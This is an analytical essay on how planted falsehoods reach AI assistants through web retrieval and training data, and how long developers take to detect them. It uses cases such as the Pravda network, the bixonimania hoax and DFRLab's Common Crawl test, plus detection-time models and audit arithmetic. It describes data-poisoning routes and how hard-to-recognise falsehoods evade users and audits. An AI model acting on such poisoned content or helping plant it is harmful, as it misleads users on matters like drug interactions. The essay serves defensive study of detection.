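Results looked better by August 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots tested by NPR and NewsGuard mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. But a month earlier, more than a year after the Pravda campaign was publicly exposed in early 2025, Nilsson-Julien (2026) had reported that Gemini and other assistants were still citing an outlet under EU sanctions,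 including its claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products.

New campaigns can also produce a lot of text quickly. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published about a hundred reports, totalling over half a million words, in nine days. The Guardian reported in August 2026 that an Israeli-funded organisation had set out to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. A researcher at the Quincy Institute traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid through subcontracts. Details on the website and in business records gave this campaign away, such as 73 unsigned reports in two days and a trail of payments, but a user who saw only a chatbot's answer would not have seen them.

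### Propaganda in training data

Falsehoods that enter through training are harder to document, because outsiders can seldom see a commercial model's training data. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and then tested whether a model had memorised any of it (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026).

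The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. These are still a tiny part of an archive that adds about two billion pages a month, but they could make up a large share of a model's training text on a narrow subject.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, in the version without assistant training. That model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. DFRLab instead tested a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The archive had saved the article at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave the model the opening, it continued the article almost word for word.

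This is good evidence that propaganda reached a major model's weights through training, but weaker evidence that an assistant built on the model would repeat the claim as true. A model can reproduce an article without asserting its claims when questioned, and the test deliberately asked for a continuation instead of asking whether the laboratories existed. DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised", which is fair about the data but doesn't establish that users received false answers.

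The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them. Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, mostly failed to get its text into the archive at all. Its pages loaded their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the crawler saved empty pages. The people behind these campaigns may have had little idea which of their efforts had worked.

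Anyone could have run this test after Meta released the model in July 2024, and DFRLab published its result in April 2026. The researchers started with a known propaganda article and looked for it in the model. Someone who started with the model would have had no obvious reason to prompt it with that article's first sentence.

### A disease that did not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a medical falsehood and watched assistants pick it up. In early 2024 her team invented "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

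Scientists invented a disease called bixonimania to test whether AI assistants would treat it as real, and they left many clues that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", his university doesn't exist, and the funders included the Galactic Triad. One paper plainly stated that the whole thing was made up. Even so, by April 2024 Copilot had called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was explaining its cause, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

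The magazine adds that ChatGPT may still have suggested the disease in 2025, which would mean the falsehood survived for about a year or more. Neither the magazine nor the disease's inventor gives a date on which each assistant stopped repeating it, so the exact survival times are unknown. These times also measure how long the assistants repeated the claim rather than how long it went undetected, since the experimenters knew from the first day that it was false.

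Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how text from the web gets into training data. But the first repetitions more likely came from retrieval, because they appeared soon after publication and a developer usually needs months to collect text, train a model on it and release the result. By 2025 newer models could also have learned the word in training, and the published answers don't show whether a given repetition came from training or retrieval.

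A tester who asked one question about sore eyes would have seen a sensible answer and missed the false claim. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that a chatbot asked about pink eyelids first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania, the made-up disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

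Then a paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Its writers had evidently not read the preprint closely, and the reviewers let the reference through. As with the Brazilian aardvark, the falsehood now had a source that looked independent, and Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible.

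Bixonimania was easier to expose than the simvastatin claim. Anyone who searched for it would have found little besides the team's own papers, and any eye specialist could have said the name was unfamiliar. It was also much less dangerous, because the researchers consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm.

| Falsehood | Placed on the web | Earliest known repetition by a model | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
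| Invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists | Early in the reporter's test | Within 24 hours | Retrieval |
| Bixonimania | Early 2024 | By April 2024 | Probably retrieval at first, possibly training later |
| Claims from the Pravda network | From 2023 | By March 2025 | Mainly retrieval, with training unproven |
| RT's article on laboratories in Ukraine | January 2023 | In a test published in April 2026 | Training |

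### What happens after a correction

If an assistant searches the web, a reliable correction published there may change its answer without any action by the developer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested this since February 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards.

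Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 from before the fact checks and six from afterwards. Many involved pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a Ryanair plane's window that Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all called real.

The fact checks often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article, which some cited. But in five of the six later errors, a model repeated its earlier mistake. Two Gemini models, for example, continued to identify a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked or how many it repeated, so its figures can't be used to calculate an error rate or a correction rate.

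The sixth error was new. Grok had falsely claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact check, it dropped that claim but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor. A developer who checked only for the original error would have counted the answer as corrected.

Google and OpenAI, the two companies that replied, both disputed the test's design. Google said that Full Fact used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its own check after Full Fact had contacted it, when corrections to many of the claims were already online. OpenAI objected that Full Fact tested its model through the API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. These are reasonable objections to using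 the results as a measure of what the public sees.

Full Fact already knew which claims to test because people were spreading them in public. Nobody would write a fact check about the simvastatin answer until someone had found it. A correction on the web also can't change what an assistant says if it answers without searching. If the correction does work, the false answer might disappear before the developer confirms it, leaving no record that it was planted.

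### How ordinary errors hide a planted one

Full Fact also asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses the answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The more common faults were giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some models' answers were also inconsistent from day to day.

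A developer who receives a complaint about a wrong answer normally tries to reproduce it. If a planted falsehood appears in 30% of the answers to a question, an employee who asks the question once has a 70% chance of seeing the correct answer and may close the complaint. If she asks ten times, the chance of missing the falsehood falls to 0.7^10, or about 3%. But reproducing the error doesn't show that someone planted it, because many ordinary errors also recur when a model has learned a common mistake or an outdated rule.

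Ordinary errors also make complaint totals harder to interpret. If a company received an average of 20,000 complaints a day about false answers, chance alone would make the daily total vary by about 141, the square root of 20,000. Five extra complaints about simvastatin would be too few to notice in that total.

Complaints about those two drugs would stand out better if the company grouped complaints by claim, as with a screen's flags, and normally received one about them only every few months. Enough people would have to complain, because a single report would still look like any of the other 20,000, and they would have to write more than "wrong answer".

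A false claim can also accompany a correct answer. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly said there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A test that checked only the answer about Prince William would have marked the reply correct.

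Even after confirming that a planted claim is false, staff would probably correct it as an ordinary error, because if they investigated every mistake as a possible attack, they would spend nearly all their time on accidents.

### No confirmed case from training

No developer of a major assistant appears to have publicly confirmed that someone corrupted specific facts in the assistant through its training. The Grok incident involved only the system prompt, the first bixonimania answers probably came from web searches, and DFRLab did not show that any assistant asserted the propaganda to users.

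This absence offers little reassurance, because such attacks are unlikely to become known. Someone would have to notice the false answer, the developer would have to recognise it as more than an ordinary error, someone would have to trace it to the training data, and the company would have to publish what it found. If any of these steps failed, the attack would stay out of the public record.

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have succeeded if such attacks rarely become public. Suppose attackers had corrupted five major assistants, and each attack independently had a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that we would have heard of none is 0.95^5, or 77%, compared with 100% if there had been no attacks. The lack of known cases therefore favours "none" over "five" by a factor of only 1.3. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing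 of none would be about 3%, and the factor would be 32.

The 5% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. It is surely higher for an attack that makes an assistant bring up South Africa in conversations about baseball than for one that changes a single drug interaction. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against many successful attacks than against a few. If there had been 100, each with a 5% chance of becoming known, the probability of hearing of none would be 0.6%.

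## Estimating the time to detection

No confirmed case exists to measure, so any estimate of the time to detection has to start from the steps between a false answer and the developer's confirmation of the error. There is some evidence for a few of these steps, and the rest are guesses. The estimate is still useful because readers can change one guess at a time and see how much the result changes.

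### The model

If the developer relies on users to find errors, the detection rate h is the product of five numbers:

h = N × a × s × r × c

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Questions per day that touch the fact |
| a | Chance that the answer contains the false version |
| s | Chance that the person reading it notices |
| r | Chance that someone who notices sends a report identifying the false claim |
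| c | Chance that the developer recognises the reported claim as false and confirms it |

The expected time to detection is 1/h days. When h is small, h is the chance of detection on a given day, as in the earlier examples. When h is above 1, it is the average number of confirmed reports per day, so at h = 10 the first would come after about 2.4 hours. The share of such falsehoods still undetected after t days is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Half of them are detected within 0.69/h days, which is sooner than the average because a minority last much longer.

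As before, detection means that the developer has confirmed the error, which is not the same as recognising that somebody planted it.

### Three falsehoods

Suppose an attacker has planted three falsehoods in an assistant as widely used as ChatGPT. The first is that a kilogram equals 2.4 pounds instead of 2.2, a conversion people ask about constantly. The second is the simvastatin answer. The third is the wrong name for the engineer who built a small harbour in the 1860s.

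| Input | Kilogram | Simvastatin | Harbour | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100,000 | 100 | 1 | Assumption, scaled from known traffic |
| a | 50% | 50% | 50% | Assumption |
| s | 20% | 5% | 1% | Assumption, with one small test behind the 5% |
| r | 1% | 1% | 1% | Assumption, guided by counts of user ratings |
| c | 10% | 10% | 10% | Assumption |
| h | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.000005 | Calculated |
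| Expected time | 2.4 hours | 400 days | About 550 years | Calculated |

Total traffic is the best-documented input. Users sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) identified seeking information as one of the three most common uses. The kilogram figure assumes that one message in 25,000 touches the conversion. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and the simvastatin figure assumes that one in 400,000 of them asks about the two drugs. The nearest guide for the harbour is Wikipedia, where the typical new article in Kumar and colleagues' comparison group drew 3.5 views a day. One question a day about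 a single fact on such a subject is probably a generous estimate.

The value of a is hard to estimate because a model's answers vary even when nobody has altered it. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) had GPT-4.1-mini list everything it could about ancient Babylon ten times, with its randomness setting at zero. Of the names that appeared in either of two runs, only about a third appeared in both. Open-ended lists vary more than answers to a direct question, so 50% is a guess, and the value of a would be lower for an assistant that looks up a drug label before answering.

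The 5% chance of noticing an error comes from a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, in which 21 people each read one answer containing a planted factual error and a link to a source that contradicted it. One person spotted the error. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%. The learners described by Stevens News did much better, with a 15% chance of both noticing and reporting an error, but the researchers paid them to look.

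User ratings give some idea of how often users report problems. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that programmers at Google rated 0.6% of their exchanges with an internal coding assistant. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users gave a thumbs-down to 1.0% of the comments an AI made on research papers. For the research tool in *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), the number of negative ratings works out to about 1.2% of the number of questions.

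These are shares of all answers, most of which were presumably fine, whereas r is the share of recognised errors that people report. In Nam and colleagues' data, the programmers reacted negatively, in their next message, to about 7% of exchanges. Even if every rating had been a complaint about one of these exchanges, they would have rated only about one in 12 of them, which gives a rough ceiling for r. A thumbs-down alone also doesn't identify the false claim, so the table assumes that r is 1%.

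There is almost no public evidence for c. It depends on how well a report stands out, and there are many medical reports. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 real health conversations, and another AI rated about one in five of them as high-risk. A developer who received complaints about even a small share of those would have little reason to pick out the one about simvastatin.

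The results differ by a factor of two million. The kilogram error would produce about 100 identifiable reports a day, so the time to a repair would depend almost entirely on how fast the company worked. In past incidents, repairs took from hours to about a month. The simvastatin error would produce one report every 40 days. The 550-year result for the harbour error means that users would almost certainly not expose it while the model was in service.

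### Which inputs matter most

Because the inputs multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the estimate tenfold. The inputs with the widest plausible ranges therefore matter most. The table below varies each input for the simvastatin case while holding the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Expected time | High value | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10 | 11 years | 1,000 | 40 days |
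| a | 10% | 5.5 years | 90% | 7 months |
| s | 0.5% | 11 years | 25% | 80 days |
| r | 0.1% | 11 years | 10% | 40 days |
| c | 1% | 11 years | 90% | 44 days |

Only *a* matters noticeably less than the rest. If the errors in the five guesses are unrelated, some will cancel out, but combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale still gives a range of about ten days to 250 years. The 400-day figure is one point in that range and deserves no special trust.

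N varies the most from fact to fact, by a factor of 100,000 in these three cases. A developer cannot control N, but can change r and c by making errors easier to report and following up on more of the reports.

A rule for handling complaints can widen the differences in detection time between facts. Suppose staff investigate a claim only when three people complain about it within 30 days. The kilogram error would reach that threshold in under an hour. The simvastatin error would draw an average of 0.75 reports in 30 days, with only a 4% chance of three or more. The rule is sensible for handling thousands of ordinary errors, but it filters out rarely reported ones, however dangerous they are.

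### Random checks by the developer

A developer doesn't have to wait for users. If k of the M facts in a model are false, and the developer checks n facts at random, the chance of finding at least one false fact is about

1 − (1 − k/M)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one check misses, and it is raised to the power n because the audit finds nothing only if all n checks miss.

M now has a rough lower limit. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 what it knew about one person, then about everything named in the answer, and so on for ten rounds. They extracted 100 million short statements about 6.1 million subjects in 18 days, for $14,136. They stopped at a limit they had set, so the model could have produced more.

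| Planted falsehoods among 100 million facts | 10,000 checks | 1 million checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5% | About 30 million |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | About 300,000 |

These figures hold only if a check on a planted falsehood always exposes it. If the false version appears in only half of the answers, the developer needs twice as many checks. If it appears only after a trigger that the checks don't include, the developer won't find it however many checks it runs.

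Extracting the facts takes less effort than finding the planted errors among them. Hu and colleagues used an automated web check on 1,000 of their extracted statements and judged 19.5% false. People who reviewed 100 by hand judged 14% false. The method pushes a model to make claims about obscure subjects, so these are not the error rates that users see. But if they held throughout an audit, 30 million checks would turn up four to six million ordinary errors along with about three of the ten planted ones. Comparing the answers with those of an earlier version would remove errors that both versions share, provided that the earlier version had not been corrupted.

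Audits that find nothing planted are easy to overrate. If n random checks all come back clean, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the share of false facts is below about 3/n, because a larger share would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 clean checks that limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 30,000 falsehoods among 100 million facts. The audit is therefore good evidence against widespread corruption but almost no evidence against a single planted fact, which it had a 99.99% chance of missing. Its result also applies only to the version, language and wording that the developer tested.

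Narrowing the pool helps far more than adding checks. If the pool is two million pairs of medicines, the developer can test every pair instead of sampling.

The developer could also sample the answers that users receive. Of 2.5 billion answers a day, about 50 would contain the simvastatin claim, so checking 10,000 at random each day would find it about once in 14 years. If the developer drew the same 10,000 from health answers only, which make up at least 5% of the total, the expected wait would fall to about 250 days, assuming the checker always recognised the error. Detection rates from separate sources add together. With user reports at 0.0025 detections a day and this audit at 0.004, the combined rate would be 0.0065 a day, for an expected wait of about 154 days.

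### Testing the model against hoaxes

If a, s, r and c were the same for every falsehood, each would be detected after the same average number of exposures, which is 40,000 questions in the simvastatin case. But in Kumar and colleagues' records of Wikipedia hoaxes, the hoaxes that lasted longer also collected more views in total.

Letting s vary between facts fixes the model. A hoax that few readers can recognise stays up longer and collects more views, while an obvious one disappears after a few views. Traffic still matters, but differences in how recognisable the hoaxes are can hide most of its effect.

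Statisticians often describe such differences with a gamma distribution, which allows for many hard cases alongside a few very easy ones. If each hoax has its own constant detection rate and these rates follow a gamma distribution, the share still undetected after t days is (1 + t/b)^(−g), where b and g are fitted to the data. For hoaxes that had survived their first day, b = 8.1 and g = 0.45 reproduce the shares that lasted another month (50%) and another year (18%). The same curve predicts that 95% would last one more day and 78% the rest of the first week, close to the observed 90% and roughly 75%.

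Under this fit, the average survival time is infinite when g is below 1, because the few hardest cases last so long that they pull the average up without limit. In practice, some other event, such as the site closing, would end them. Even so, the expected time, 1/h, is a poor summary for a mixed group of falsehoods, and the share detected by a given date is a better one.

The same thing happens in the simvastatin case if we replace the single 5% with a mixture. Suppose half of all falsehoods with this much traffic have a 9.9% chance of being noticed by each reader, and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The average chance is still 5%, but the half that is easier to notice would last an average of 202 days and the other half 20,000 days, or about 55 years. After 400 days, 56% of all these falsehoods would remain undetected, compared with 37% when every falsehood had the same chance.

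### How an assistant differs from an encyclopaedia

New falsehoods on Wikipedia are detected at a high rate for a few hours because the edit history is public and volunteers review changes. An assistant has no such period, so Wikipedia's lower detection rate after those first hours is the better comparison.

Conversations with an assistant are also private. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that when an assistant's health advice fails, clinicians, relatives and regulators don't see it. They could study such failures only because 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their chat histories. A second reader of a Wikipedia article sees the same text as the first, but an assistant can give two people different answers. Someone who asks it to confirm an alarming answer that a friend received may get the correct one and conclude that the friend misread it.

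Repair also differs, because a Wikipedia reader can fix an error immediately, so r and c matter much less there than they do for an assistant. But when the company repairs an assistant, everyone who uses its app benefits at once. The company could, in principle, then search its records for people who had received the false answer, whereas Wikipedia can't tell who has read a page.

### When a new model replaces the old one

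Unlike Wikipedia articles, models are eventually retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eleven retired Claude models with a date in their names. They left service between 12 and 25 months after that date, with a median of about 14 months. Newer models are on a similar schedule. For example, Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5.2 in service until at least 9 November 2027.

At a detection rate of 0.0025 a day, the simvastatin falsehood would have a 35% chance of reaching the end of a 14-month term undetected. The harbour falsehood would have a 99.8% chance. Retiring the model would then remove the falsehood without anyone knowing it had existed, unless the new model shared it.

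A developer can remove a model from its app while still selling access to it. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but keep them available through the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that existing conversations would continue with newer models. A falsehood in a removed model could therefore disappear from the app most people use but persist in other companies' products that use the model.

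Whether the successor inherits the falsehood matters more than the exact date. If each new model has a chance q of inheriting it, an undetected falsehood lasts an average of 1/(1 − q) generations. At 14 months per generation, the average is 28 months if q is 50% and nearly 12 years if q is 90%.

AI models have inherited accidental errors from their training data. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. A mistranslation from Farsi later put the term into new papers. When the researchers gave GPT-3 fragments of the original papers, it consistently completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models most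 likely picked it up from Common Crawl, the public web archive, which would explain why models from two companies share it.

Completing a fragment is not the same as telling a user that the technique exists. Nobody had tried to remove the phrase before it was discovered, but the same would be true of an undetected planted falsehood. Even after discovery, as Snoswell and colleagues note, a filter for the phrase would also delete articles explaining that it is nonsense.

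Other routes between models look less reliable. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found almost no poisoned content in text that poisoned models wrote for training other models. The prompts developers use to generate such text seldom touch the attacker's subject, so even heavy poisoning rarely shows up in it. The paper's own attack is designed to get around this. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) cites several experiments on classifiers in which distillation, where one model learns to imitate another, passed on hidden behaviour. An ordinary false claim still seems most likely to spread between models through web pages. A page that stays online can enter each new data set, although *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that filtering and later training would often weaken its effect.

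Newer models don't necessarily give safer health advice either. In all four countries that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, the share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought harder questions to later models, so the rise doesn't show that the models got worse, but it is a reason not to rely on an upgrade to remove old errors.

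### The cases for quick and for slow detection

Someone who expects quick detection would dispute r and c. The 1% for reporting assumes people have to press a button and explain themselves, but many users object in the conversation instead. Nam and colleagues' software found positive or negative reactions in about 8% of exchanges, over 13 times the share that had ratings. When it marked a message as negative, human readers agreed 85% of the time.

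If 10% of the people who noticed the simvastatin error challenged the assistant, and the developer's software grouped those objections by claim well enough to confirm half of them, the expected time to detection would fall from 400 days to eight. Growth in users would also shorten it, and ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). Experts use these tools too. OpenAI's healthcare report cites a survey in which 41% of American pharmacists used generative AI at work at least weekly, though it doesn't show that they asked about drug interactions.

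Those who expect slow detection would dispute the value of s. A competent attacker would pick a falsehood that few readers could recognise, on a subject that experts look up elsewhere, rather than leave the error to chance. Better reporting tools don't help if nobody notices the error. If s were 0.1%, and c were 1% because a lone complaint looks like any other, the simvastatin falsehood would last about 550 years by this calculation, as long as the harbour one.

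The argument for quick detection is clearly stronger for the kilogram, because no plausible value of s is low enough to offset so many questions from people who know the answer. The argument for slow detection is stronger for an error chosen to be hard to recognise, since the hoax records show that a large audience doesn't make up for a lack of knowledgeable readers. Searching conversations for objections could narrow the gap, but it would miss a pharmacist who sees the wrong answer and closes the window without objecting.

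A developer could replace three of the five guesses with measurements without planting any falsehoods. It could find 1,000 ordinary errors in its assistant's answers about medicines, then use its records to count how many people had received each one, how many had objected, and how many of the errors its staff had already confirmed. The resulting detection times would probably be too short, because ordinary errors may be easier to recognise than falsehoods chosen by an attacker.
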